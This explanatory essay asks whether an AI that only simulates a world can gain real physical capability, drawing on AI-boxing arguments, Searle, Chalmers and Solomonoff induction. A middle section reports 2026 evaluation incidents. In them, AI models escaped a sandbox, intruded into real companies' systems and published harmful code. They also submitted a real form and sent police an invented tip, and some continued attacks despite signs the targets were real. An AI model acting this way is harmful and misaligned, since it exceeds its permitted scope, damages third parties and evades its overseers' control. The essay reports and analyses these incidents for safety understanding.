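# Can an AI that only simulates a world gain real physical capabilities?

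## The question and the distinctions it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a program running on chips that take in electricity, give off heat and exchange signals with other machines. Some accounts of the dangers of advanced AI suppose that a sufficiently intelligent program could start with no body or laboratory, work out how the real world behaves from whatever data it holds, and end up able to rearrange matter as it chooses. In some versions, it does this by exploiting physics that no human knows. These accounts combine several claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

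Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, gave the idea its strongest form in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). Its characters are humans, brighter on average than real ones, who live inside a computer simulation. By analogy, an AI on a human-built computer is in their position. The beings who run the simulation are slow and dim, and live in a universe with different physics. For a long time, the humans' only input from outside is a pattern of flickering stars, at one bit per second. From it they infer much of the outer universe's physics, and later the psychology of its inhabitants. They talk the beings into giving them an Internet connection, which takes about half an hour of the beings' time, and work out the network protocols in five more minutes. They read the beings' physics papers, solve the local counterpart of protein folding (predicting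 the shape that a protein chain takes up), send disguised orders to laboratories, and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into microscopic machines, which build better ones. All this takes three days for the beings and half a billion years for the humans.

In the story, the humans can move matter in the outer universe only once they have a network, some laboratories and a stranger to do the mixing. Each of these is an output channel, meaning any route by which a program's results change something outside its host hardware (the real chips, memory and power supply on which a simulation runs). The humans do gain physical capability, the ability to bring about a chosen change in matter outside that hardware, but they borrow every tool they use. They even decide not to probe the simulation for bugs, for fear of shutting themselves down.

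A more radical version removes the network, the laboratories and the stranger, leaving the program with only its host hardware. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, leaves open whether anyone can rule out that an AI in a sealed computing environment would reach "unknown physical domains", and whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a seal is nearer 20% or 80%. The entry illustrates the worry with someone in the 10th century who wants a cooler house. They might move it to a cooler place or run a stream through the living room. Even if they were given the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to cool anything, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature. On the other side, the entry gives the example of chemists, who know their subject well enough to be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into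 gold with ordinary reagents.

The popular form of the argument compares humans facing AI to chimpanzees facing humans. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a chimp up a tree feels safe from humans because it cannot conceive of ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The essay also gives the more sober reply that humans can at least tell stories about things they cannot build, such as starships, so perhaps nothing remains that is as inconceivable to us as helicopters are to chimps. Both comparisons are about minds, and neither provides the fact that the radical version of the argument needs about what a processor can do to the matter around it.

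### What hangs on the answer

If a program can affect the physical world only through its output channels, people can limit its physical capabilities by restricting those channels. But if it could also act on the world through the chips it runs on, those restrictions would make people feel safer than they are.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, take the conventional side of this, at least for the sake of argument. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that stopping an AI from affecting the world is not very hard. One could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. Such a system would be "safe, but useless". They worry about what happens when somebody wants to use it. Suppose the AI can talk to one person,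 Alice, who will follow its instructions to build some miraculous technology. She will have to carry out steps that she does not understand, and at that point she is in effect the AI's arms and legs. This argument does not depend on exotic physics.

Another page of the supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, lists the channels an AI might use: people it pays, blackmails, tricks or asks, anything a remote worker or hacker can do online, robots, and a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. It compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* uses the same comparison and names Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the Mexican drug trafficker. The comparison is a good one, and it illustrates the importance of channels. A prisoner who runs a cartel remains confined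 and acts through people who carry out his orders.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI companies have largely stopped trying to isolate their systems, and now connect them to the Internet and let them run code. Because deployed systems already have many channels to the outside world, the radical version matters mainly for plans to contain future systems and for estimating how much of the risk access controls could remove.

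### Three ways to simulate a world

A simulated world is a set of states and rules that a program computes, and its rules need not resemble real physics. An AI can relate to such a world in quite different ways.

The AI can be an agent inside the simulated world. A program that steers a character through a video game is in this position, and so are Yudkowsky's humans. Everything the program perceives comes from the game's rules. If the programmer has set gravity to half its real strength, an agent that drops a thousand virtual stones will learn that value very precisely but nothing about the Earth. Some AI safety proposals would deliberately put advanced systems in such worlds, so that people can watch them act freely in a virtual environment before giving them access to the real one.

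An AI can also generate or predict a world. A world model is a learned program that predicts what will happen next in an environment. Given a frame of video from a moving car and a steering command, it might produce plausible next frames. It learns its rules from recordings instead of having people write them, so a model trained on real video contains real information about streets and cars, along with errors where the recordings covered too little.

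An AI system can also use a simulation as a tool. For example, it can use engineering software that computes the flow of air over a wing from equations physicists already trust, much as a person uses a calculator. The results may surprise the user, but they cannot reveal a force that the equations omit, because they follow from those equations and the programmer's approximations.

Real systems mix these arrangements (an agent can train inside a world model), so the labels matter less than where the information about reality came from. A designer may have supplied it, it may come from recordings, or it may follow from established physics. Without any of these sources, the agent can learn only from the simulated world's own rules and anything that leaks through from the host hardware.

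### Four things a program might gain

Knowledge of real physics is the most modest possible gain. An AI needs data that correlate with the real world to acquire it, and the dispute is over how little is enough. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

The Astral Codex Ten essay reports a small test of how much a program can infer from a picture. Its author asked OpenAI's o3 model to locate five pictures, four of them private photographs. The model placed a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico about 110 miles from the true spot. It correctly placed a patch of rocks with the flag of an imaginary country near Gorak Shep in Nepal. But it placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest, could not identify a college dormitory, and ranked the correct answer, the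 Mekong, only fourth for a brown rectangle of river water. The author concluded that the model was making very good use of cues people can understand, such as vegetation, sky and rock type. The test is evidence of what a model can infer when its training has already taught it a great deal about what the world looks like, but it is not evidence about whether a program can move anything.

A program that controls a robot can practise skills in simulation far faster than a real machine can move, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit this method with impressive recent progress. Whether those skills work in reality depends on the reality gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real world respond to the same action. A controller can cross that gap without an explicit theory of physics, just as a child can learn to catch a ball without one.

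A program might also produce designs that work when somebody builds them, such as a drug, an engine or a molecule that assembles itself. Even a perfect design has no physical effect until it leaves the computer, and the calculation behind a design may be wrong or incomplete, which people normally find out by testing. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also from the supplement, argues that better thinking can replace many tests, but concedes that even extremely fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results.

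Only one of these gains, control over matter through the program's own chips, would give physical capability without an output channel. A program determines which circuits switch and when. The claim is that some pattern of switching on ordinary hardware (mass-produced processors and memory, with no laboratory instruments attached) would push on matter outside the computer in a way the program controls.

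Success at one of these is poor evidence for another. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) uses a chess program to explain why. A novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. The LessWrong entry adds that no agent, however intelligent, can make a surprising move in tic-tac-toe. How far an agent can exceed what its observers foresee depends on what the domain allows, so a robot that learned to walk in simulation is no evidence that a chip can act at a distance.

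### From simulated rules down to physical law

We can describe a virtual stone's fall in a simulated room at several levels. The top level is a rule that adds gΔt to the stone's speed at every step of length Δt, where g is a number that stands for gravity. A program implements this rule as a list of instructions for adding and multiplying. The program runs on digital logic, circuits of "gates" that carry out each addition by turning zeros and ones into other zeros and ones. The gates consist of transistors, tiny electrical switches whose electrons obey quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. Real gravity also pulls on the chip, but it has no effect on g.

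Each layer normally hides the one below it because many different lower-level states count as the same higher-level state. On a hypothetical chip that runs at 0.8 volts, any voltage below 0.3 counts as a zero and any above 0.5 as a one. If electrical noise lifts a wire from 0 to 0.1 volts, the next gate still reads a zero and outputs a clean voltage, so small errors don't accumulate. The circuit also uses a clock so that it reads each result only after the voltages have settled. A wire with a capacitance of one femtofarad, a plausible size for a short connection on a chip, holds about 5,000 electrons' worth of charge at 0.8 volts, so a few electrons more or fewer don't change the bit.

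The upper layers work the same way. Many arrangements of gates can perform the same addition, and many programs can simulate the same falling stone. Programmers rely on this, since otherwise software would behave differently when the hardware got warmer.

Hiding the physics from a program limits what it can control as well as what information it can get. A program can add two numbers, but no instruction moves one particular electron two nanometres to the left. The separation between layers is imperfect, though. If a program has access to a clock, it can time its own operations, which reveals something about the memory it runs on. A chip that overheats may slow down, and a voltage that strays across the threshold turns a zero into a one. Any argument that software can reach the underlying physics has to start from exceptions like these.

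### New laws, new consequences and unmodelled properties

"Unknown physics" is a loose phrase, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from its looseness.

In the strict sense it means a new law: a particle, force or rule of behaviour absent from established physics. A fifth force would be one. Physicists recognise four fundamental forces (gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces), and they often describe a possible fifth as a correction to the gravitational energy of two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

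$$V(r) = -\frac{G m_1 m_2}{r}\left(1 + \alpha e^{-r/\lambda}\right)$$

The part before the bracket is Newton's. The number α is the strength of the extra force relative to gravity, and λ is the distance over which that force fades. In established physics, α is zero, and no experiment has confirmed a nonzero value.

A new consequence of known law is an effect that established physics allows but nobody had predicted or used. Superconductivity, the flow of electric current with no resistance, shows how large such an effect can be. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in 1911, in mercury cooled to about four degrees above absolute zero. Quantum mechanics was developed in the mid-1920s, but John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer didn't show how superconductivity follows from it until 1957. Their explanation required no new force. Vibrations of the metal's atoms bind electrons into pairs,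 and the pairs flow freely. Superconductivity is a slightly imperfect example because the experiment came before the theory, but a physicist in 1930 who knew the equations and had never heard of the mercury result would probably not have predicted it.

The label depends on what was known at the time. The air conditioner relied on laws that no one knew in the 10th century, but for an engineer around 1900 it was a new use of textbook laws. The modern case against undiscovered laws that matter in daily life rests on the Core Theory (the Standard Model of particle physics plus general relativity for weak gravity).

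An unmodelled property is a real behaviour of a device that its designers' simplified description leaves out. For example, a logic diagram shows two neighbouring wires as independent, but on the chip they act as the plates of a small capacitor, so a voltage change on one disturbs the other. Suppose a quarter of the change gets across and nothing holds the second wire firmly at its own voltage. A swing of 0.8 volts then produces a bump of 0.2 volts, which stays under the illustrative chip's lower threshold of 0.3 volts and disappears at the next gate. If the wires on both sides of the second wire switch together, the bump reaches 0.4 volts, which is between the two thresholds, and the next gate may read it as a 0 or a 1. Chip engineers know about this interference and check for it with more detailed models, but a programmer working from the logic diagram would not suspect it.

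Writers on superintelligence often agree that physics will constrain it, but they differ on whether known physics will. *The Power of Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as having any amount of thinking power while remaining subject to the physical laws of our universe, whatever those turn out to be. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* goes further and claims that such a system very likely won't overturn the laws people already know. The difference between these claims leaves room for new laws, meaning laws that hold but that nobody has found. An argument from established physics can greatly narrow that room. It is much less effective at ruling out new consequences of known laws, because physicists can solve their equations exactly only for fairly simple systems. It does almost nothing to rule out unmodelled properties, which people find by examining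 the device.

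## What a running simulation does to the world outside it

A computer that simulates a storm does physical work, so it must have some effect on the room it stands in, but that effect isn't rain. As the philosopher John Searle observed in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), nobody supposes that a simulated rainstorm will leave us drenched, or that a simulated fire will burn the neighbourhood down. He used these examples to make it look obvious that a computer which simulates understanding does not thereby understand anything. Philosophers still dispute that conclusion, but his point about storms and fires is much easier to defend.

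Searle starts by defining a program as a set of rules for changing symbols based only on their shape. A rule such as "replace 01 with 10" works the same way whether 01 stands for a raindrop, a price or nothing.

One program can therefore run on very different materials. Searle mentions a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1976. Searle adds that a program could also run on water pipes, wind machines or a person with a rulebook.

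The same program can run on different materials with different side effects, so the side effects can't come from the program. A computer built out of leaky water pipes might well soak its operator while simulating a storm, but it would soak the operator just as much while simulating a drought. On any material, the program guarantees only that each arrangement of symbols will produce the next one.

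However, getting wet requires water, and if a program guarantees only a succession of symbols, running it is not enough to wet anyone. Elsewhere in the paper, Searle remarks that nobody would expect to produce milk or sugar by simulating lactation or photosynthesis, and he thinks the mind is as likely as these processes to depend on particular chemistry.

### When a simulated activity is the real thing

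The usual reply is that Searle chose a convenient example. Suppose someone writes a program that simulates a pocket calculator, down to the buttons, and types in 17 × 23. The simulated calculator gives 391, which is the correct answer. Likewise, a person who loses to a simulated chess player has lost a game of chess. If simulating arithmetic or chess can amount to actually doing it, Searle needs a further reason to treat understanding like the storms.

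Searle allows that his desk adding machine has "calculating capacities", but denies that it has any idea what its symbols mean. He also thinks "information processing" is ambiguous. He says computers don't process information in the sense that people do when they think about arithmetic. They do it in a weaker sense that also applies to thermostats, stomachs and rainstorms, and an outside observer has to interpret the results. This distinction may or may not rescue his argument about minds, but the weaker sense is enough for physical capability. If a program finds a safe's combination and somebody dials it, the safe opens whether or not the program understands what a safe is.

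A calculator's adding consists of handling information, while a storm's raining consists of moving matter and energy. Any device that produces the right output symbols for its input symbols adds. A description of rain needs units such as litres and joules.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more careful version of this test. He calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives any change that leaves the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts intact. Flying isn't one, because an aeroplane could keep the same internal pattern while standing on the ground. Digestion isn't one either, since metal parts could copy the pattern without breaking down any food. In Chalmers's view, a simulation of something is a real instance of it only if being that thing is an organisational invariant. He thinks having a mind is an organisational invariant, as adding is. Searle disagrees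 about minds, but both accept that a simulated storm isn't a real storm.

A simulated explosion does not release the energy of a real one. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4 million joules, while a program that simulates the explosion stores a number representing that energy. The program may still correctly predict how hard the blast would press on a nearby wall, and that prediction is real information, just as a calculator's answer is.

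A simulated code-breaker can break real ciphers, but only if it does the work instead of depicting it. When a character in a spy game types for ten seconds and announces that he has cracked the enemy's cipher, he hasn't broken anything, because the programmer wrote that line in advance. But if a program that simulates a wartime code-breaking machine wheel by wheel finds the key to a real intercepted message, it recovers the text the sender wrote.

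A simulation can do only part of a chemist's work. Chemists decide which molecule to make and in what order to combine the ingredients, and a program can do that as well as its knowledge of chemistry allows. They also heat, filter and weigh real materials. A program that only simulates those steps makes no product, even if it reports a yield of 3.2 grams. This case is the easiest to get wrong because a recipe and the substance it makes can have the same name.

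An argument is the same information whoever composed it, but persuasion also requires someone whose mind changes. A simulated persuader that wins over a simulated juror has persuaded nobody. A real juror who reads the same sentences may vote differently, and a real defendant may go free. So the test identifies which of a simulation's products are genuine, but not whether any of them reaches a person or a machine.

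### Virtual objects as real objects

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, meaning data structures that exist physically in a computer and have effects of their own. On this view, the simulated storm is real as a digital object. Similarly, a sword that people pay money for in an online game is a pattern of stored charge. It changes other patterns, such as the one that records an opponent's health, and the screen turns some of these changes into light.

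Chalmers rightly holds that something real happens when a simulation runs. On his account, a virtual raindrop has the powers of a data structure, which can alter other data and, with a screen attached, the colour of some pixels. He doesn't claim that it is a drop of H₂O, just as he doesn't think a virtual kitten is a biological kitten.

Chalmers holds that, for people who have always lived in a simulation, rain is real rain made of bits. His claim concerns life inside the simulation, so it is compatible with what Searle wrote about storms. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, rain wets the simulated humans but not the beings who run their world.

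### A bomb and a breeze

The computer directly affects its surroundings by drawing power, warming the room and giving off weak radio waves, which changing electric currents produce. These effects depend on how its circuits switch, not on what their zeros and ones represent. Each time a wire on the chip goes from zero to one and back, the power supply delivers a little charge, and the energy ends up as heat. The total energy used depends on how many wires switch, how often they switch and how much current steadily leaks.

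For example, a program might simulate a cube of air 100 metres on a side, divided into a million cells of one cubic metre each. It stores the pressure, temperature and wind in every cell and updates them all 10,000 times, in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, using the standard equations for a flowing gas. Simulating one second therefore takes ten billion cell updates. If the processor draws 300 watts and takes ten minutes, it turns 180,000 joules of electricity into heat, enough to bring about half a litre of water to the boil.

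For the breeze, the programmer sets the wind in every cell to two metres per second. The cube would hold about 1.2 million kilograms of air, so the simulated energy of motion is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.2\times10^{6}\ \text{kg} \times (2\ \text{m/s})^2 = 2.4\ \text{million joules.}$$

To simulate the bomb, the programmer starts with still air and adds the energy of a tonne of TNT, about 4.2 billion joules, to the central cell. That is about 1,750 times the energy of the simulated breeze, but both runs need the same number of updates and produce nearly the same heat. The programmer can simulate a bigger bomb by entering a larger number in that cell, and the processor will still draw 300 watts.

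The match is only approximate. In a steady breeze, neighbouring cells hold the same numbers, so fewer wires flip between calculations than in the middle of a blast, and the chip may run slightly cooler. Practical blast software also uses smaller cells and shorter steps where the pressure changes sharply, so a bomb usually takes more computation than a breeze. But these differences come from the bit patterns and the number of operations, and the same patterns and operations can represent different things. For example, a change of variables turns the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar into one that banks use to price stock options. One run of one program can therefore represent either a cooling bar or an option close to its expiry date, and it uses the same amount of electricity either way.

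To affect the room through the chip alone, someone would have to control when its circuits switch. A program that simulates a breeze could be used for this just as well as one that simulates a bomb. The energies and fields this switching could produce need a separate calculation.

### Output channels

Searle's argument is about what a program guarantees on every machine that could run it, but a particular machine may do much more. Searle himself imagines sitting inside a robot, following written rules to match Chinese symbols he cannot read with other Chinese symbols. Unknown to him, some of the symbols come from the robot's camera, and some that he hands back drive the motors in its arms and legs. The robot's legs move even though, Searle concludes, neither he nor the robot understands anything.

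Exactly the same flight-control program can run in a simulator and in an airliner. In both, it might calculate that the rudder should turn five degrees to the left. In the simulator the result goes to a graphics routine, and in the airliner it goes to a hydraulic actuator. An inspector who read every line of the program but never saw the wiring could not tell where it was running. Saying that a program "only simulates" therefore describes what it is connected to, and stops being true if someone connects it to equipment like the actuator.

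The thing at the other end of an output channel usually supplies the energy as well, so the amount of computation no longer limits the size of the effect. Without such a channel, the processor in the bomb example could give off no more energy as heat than it drew as electricity. But a message that opens a sluice gate in a dam carries a minute fraction of a joule, and every tonne of water that then falls 100 metres releases about a million joules.

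A running simulation affects the outside world most directly through machines such as valves, vehicles and printers. Laboratories can make substances that a simulated chemist can only design. If a sound recipe from the chemist goes to a company that makes molecules to order, the company will produce some grams of the real substance and post them. A weather centre's simulated hurricane has no real wind or rain, but it can lead 100,000 people to evacuate inland if officials believe the forecast.

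Networks give access to all of these, and they raise a special difficulty because breaking into a computer consists of handling information. A practice server that belongs to an invented company can run the same software as a real company's server. By the test above, a simulated break-in is a real break-in, into a machine whose owner has agreed to it. If the address turns out to belong to someone who hasn't agreed, as happened several times in 2026, the program can do exactly what it did before.

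### Tests that were connected to the Internet

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In these tests, called capture-the-flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another computer. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without Internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

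Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model got into another company's application before it stopped. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software into a public library from which programmers download code. The library's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 outside systems had run it and the model had got into a security company's infrastructure. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. A search of about 481 million transcripts had found no others of similar severity.

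Other developers had also employed Irregular. OpenAI reported in a post that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular test (quoted in Willison, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, 2026). Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's service (Pardesi and Dey, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Two days later, Irregular would not say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Google, another affected client, confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Constantin, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, 2026).

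Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that all these disclosures stem from one issue in a single evaluation scenario, which it has since fixed. Anthropic had described a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents, so the two companies either count scenarios differently or disagree. Constantin argues that a fault at one supplier points to a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would be evidence of what the models can do. Supplier management does seem to explain how the open connection came to be there, but the models' abilities matter too, because a chess program with the same connection would have done no harm.

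In another case, the models opened the connection themselves. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic began its own review in response. A list of a program's output channels therefore has to include any that the program can open for itself.

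### What the models took their targets to be

If the models thought everything they encountered was part of the exercise, they resemble an actor who fires a prop gun that someone else has loaded. Anthropic gave roughly this account in July and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI likewise said its model mistook the real website for part of the simulated environment. In the statement Reuters carried, Meta compared its case with the earlier ones but did not say what its model thought the target was.

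Six weeks later, Anthropic retracted the simple version, which had relied on the models' written reasoning. Anthropic now judged that this reasoning was biased towards concluding that the Internet was simulated.

The bias took different forms. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, assumed it was a permitted part of the exercise, and carried on. The research model spent a long time checking whether the Internet was real and concluded that it was looking at a replica of the entire Internet. It later corrected itself and stopped at once. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most re-runs, so the stop may have been luck.

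Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This comparison is less damning than it looks because the copies saw each result without the preceding context. That context included an instruction saying that there was no Internet access, and a model that trusted the instruction had some reason to discount what it saw.

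Anthropic's experiments with an edited record are stronger evidence. Researchers went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful software and added evidence that the Internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45%. When researchers added a single line stating outright that the machine was live on the public Internet, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic used other AI models to classify most of these results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between them.

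The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had trouble with Mythos 5 in a test that deliberately gave the model Internet access, a difference that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. The model had to retrieve data from a simulated network. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*, it failed, then tried to get the owner of a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to accept harmful changes. The plan needed a person to act on the model's output, and it failed. The institute later found that the model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated, and that attacks became no rarer when it was told explicitly that a real person was involved. This fits poorly with the effect of Anthropic's single added line, although the two experiments used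 different situations and wording. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (26 October 2026) reported that Anthropic had also judged the model's behaviour in this test severe.

A later batch of cases, which Anthropic considers much less serious, includes a clear example of how an Internet connection can let a practice task affect the real world. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, apparently as sample text for a web page. The police department's filter marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the unit that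 would have acted on it. Anthropic has since cut off Internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In all of these cases, the models mainly changed data on other people's computers when they affected anything outside their host hardware. Changing data is a physical change, but it involves very little matter. Ways for models to act on larger objects are being developed. Anthropic has announced a research preview of a shared specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices safely, and its first users are scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

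## How much real physics can be inferred from limited observation

A program needs accurate predictions of how its outputs will affect the outside world to use an output channel well. Much of the argument over how little data those predictions require has been about one short story and one sentence about an apple.

### The message in the stars

In *That Alien Message*, the first run of flickering stars lasts about a month and a half. Within two minutes, people on Earth notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and that each group resembles the one before. After nearly five hours, the message starts to repeat itself, though not exactly, at the 16,385th bit, so a row must contain 512 groups. The whole message is a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with four eight-bit numbers in each cell, for a total of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

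After years of work, two explanations survive. The grid might be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, or it might show a cellular automaton, in which cells change according to a fixed local rule. People worry about theories that merely fit existing data, so they show new students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Ten years later, a second grid arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space but looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid contains information about acceleration and forces a major revision, while the fourth adds little.

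The story isn't evidence that any of this would work, but its characters use a sound method. They also have several grids, decades to think, and senders who are trying to show them something. Yudkowsky goes much further when he claims that three webcam frames of a falling apple would be enough to suggest general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity). He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

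### What one bit can do

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of data is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Before any data arrive, a program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. As the data come in, the procedure discards every program whose output disagrees with them, and it predicts the next bit from the weights of the programs that remain:

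$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x}2^{-\ell(p)},\qquad P(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Here U(p) is the output of program p on some fixed reference computer, x is the data so far, and b is the next bit. A theory that takes 100 more bits to write down than its rival starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable, and needs about 100 bits of favourable evidence to catch up. Nobody can carry out the procedure, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever produce its next bit. It is still useful as an upper limit on what anyone could learn.

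Yudkowsky states the limit as follows. One more bit of data can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose programs with a share q of the remaining weight predict a 1, and the others predict a 0. A 1 then has probability q and removes the share 1 − q, while a 0 has probability 1 − q and removes the share q. The expected loss is

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)\le\tfrac12.$$

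A surprising bit can remove more weight than this. If q is 0.1 and a 1 arrives, 90% of the weight disappears. But that should happen only one time in ten, and the expected loss is 18%.

This limit is very high when there are many bits. Twenty bits could single out one hypothesis from about a million equally likely ones, and an uncompressed 640 by 480 pixel webcam frame contains about 7.4 million bits. If the basic laws of physics fit into a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits), as one of Yudkowsky's defenders guessed, a single frame appears to contain more than enough bits to identify them. Yudkowsky is right that people who object that "there is a limit" have seldom worked out what it is.

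He also names two conditions that lower the limit. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. So the only bits that count are those that would have been different if the law of gravity were different, and very few of the 7.4 million meet that condition.

### Having a hypothesis and having grounds to act on it

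Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. Taken literally, this is easy to achieve, because Solomonoff's procedure gives some weight to every computable hypothesis before the first frame arrives. The important questions are how much weight a hypothesis has and whether that is enough to justify acting on it.

For two theories A and B and some data D, Bayes' rule gives

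$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}.$$

If two theories predict the same pixels, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent still favours whichever theory it favoured before it looked. At the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is too small a difference for any webcam to detect.

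The difference does matter to someone building a satellite navigation system. A clock on a navigation satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in those 38 microseconds. An agent that still considered a thousand theories possible, including general relativity, would not know which correction to apply.

Even if the agent had settled on the right theory, it could measure only one number from the video of the falling apple, the acceleration g, and only in pixels per frame squared, because the video doesn't include the apple's size or the length of a frame. In Newton's theory, g equals GM/R², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and R is its radius. One measurement can't determine three unknowns, so the agent would still have to measure something else.

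### Two apples and a webcam

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, answered Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The essay assumes that the AI can work out how the images are encoded, and grants that the first few frames would teach it a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the pattern near its centre shifts more than the pattern near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows that things can speed up.

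A video of a falling apple becomes repetitive after the first few frames. Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers a millimetre at the apple's distance. The apple then falls about 11 pixels further in each interval than in the one before. Three positions give one estimate of the acceleration, and errors of half a pixel could make that estimate wrong by almost a fifth. The fourth frame is the first that can test whether the acceleration is constant. Later frames mostly refine the agent's estimate, and titotal asks what frame 2,001 would add to the first 2,000.

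Getting from "things fall" to "masses attract each other" is much harder. titotal imagines two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, and calculates how strongly they attract each other. The essay prints the number for the force again as the number for the acceleration, which makes the apples' movement more than ten times too small. The correct figures are

$$F=\frac{Gm^2}{d^2}=\frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times0.1^2}{0.5^2}\approx2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{N},\qquad a=\frac{F}{m}\approx2.7\times10^{-11}\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

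In ten seconds each apple moves ½at², or about 1.3 nanometres, roughly a millionth of the width of a one-millimetre pixel. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days that titotal gives. The corrected numbers make the AI's task slightly easier but don't change the conclusion. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the apples. The AI can't simply average out the wind over many videos, because two apples side by side alter the flow of air between them, which could push them together or apart.

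If anything, the webcam footage counts against attraction between objects, because two apples fall at the same rate and get no closer to each other. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI has to suppose that there is an object out of view about 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. Other explanations don't require such an object. The ground might pull equally on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship.

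Even if the AI guesses that masses attract each other, it still has to find out how the force changes with distance. The Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million over a one-metre drop. This moves the apple about 50 nanometres, or one twenty-thousandth of a pixel, from where a constant pull would have put it.

The blade of grass poses a similar problem. Its shape depends on its weight, its density and the stiffness of its cells, none of which is visible. Many combinations of these would produce the same bend.

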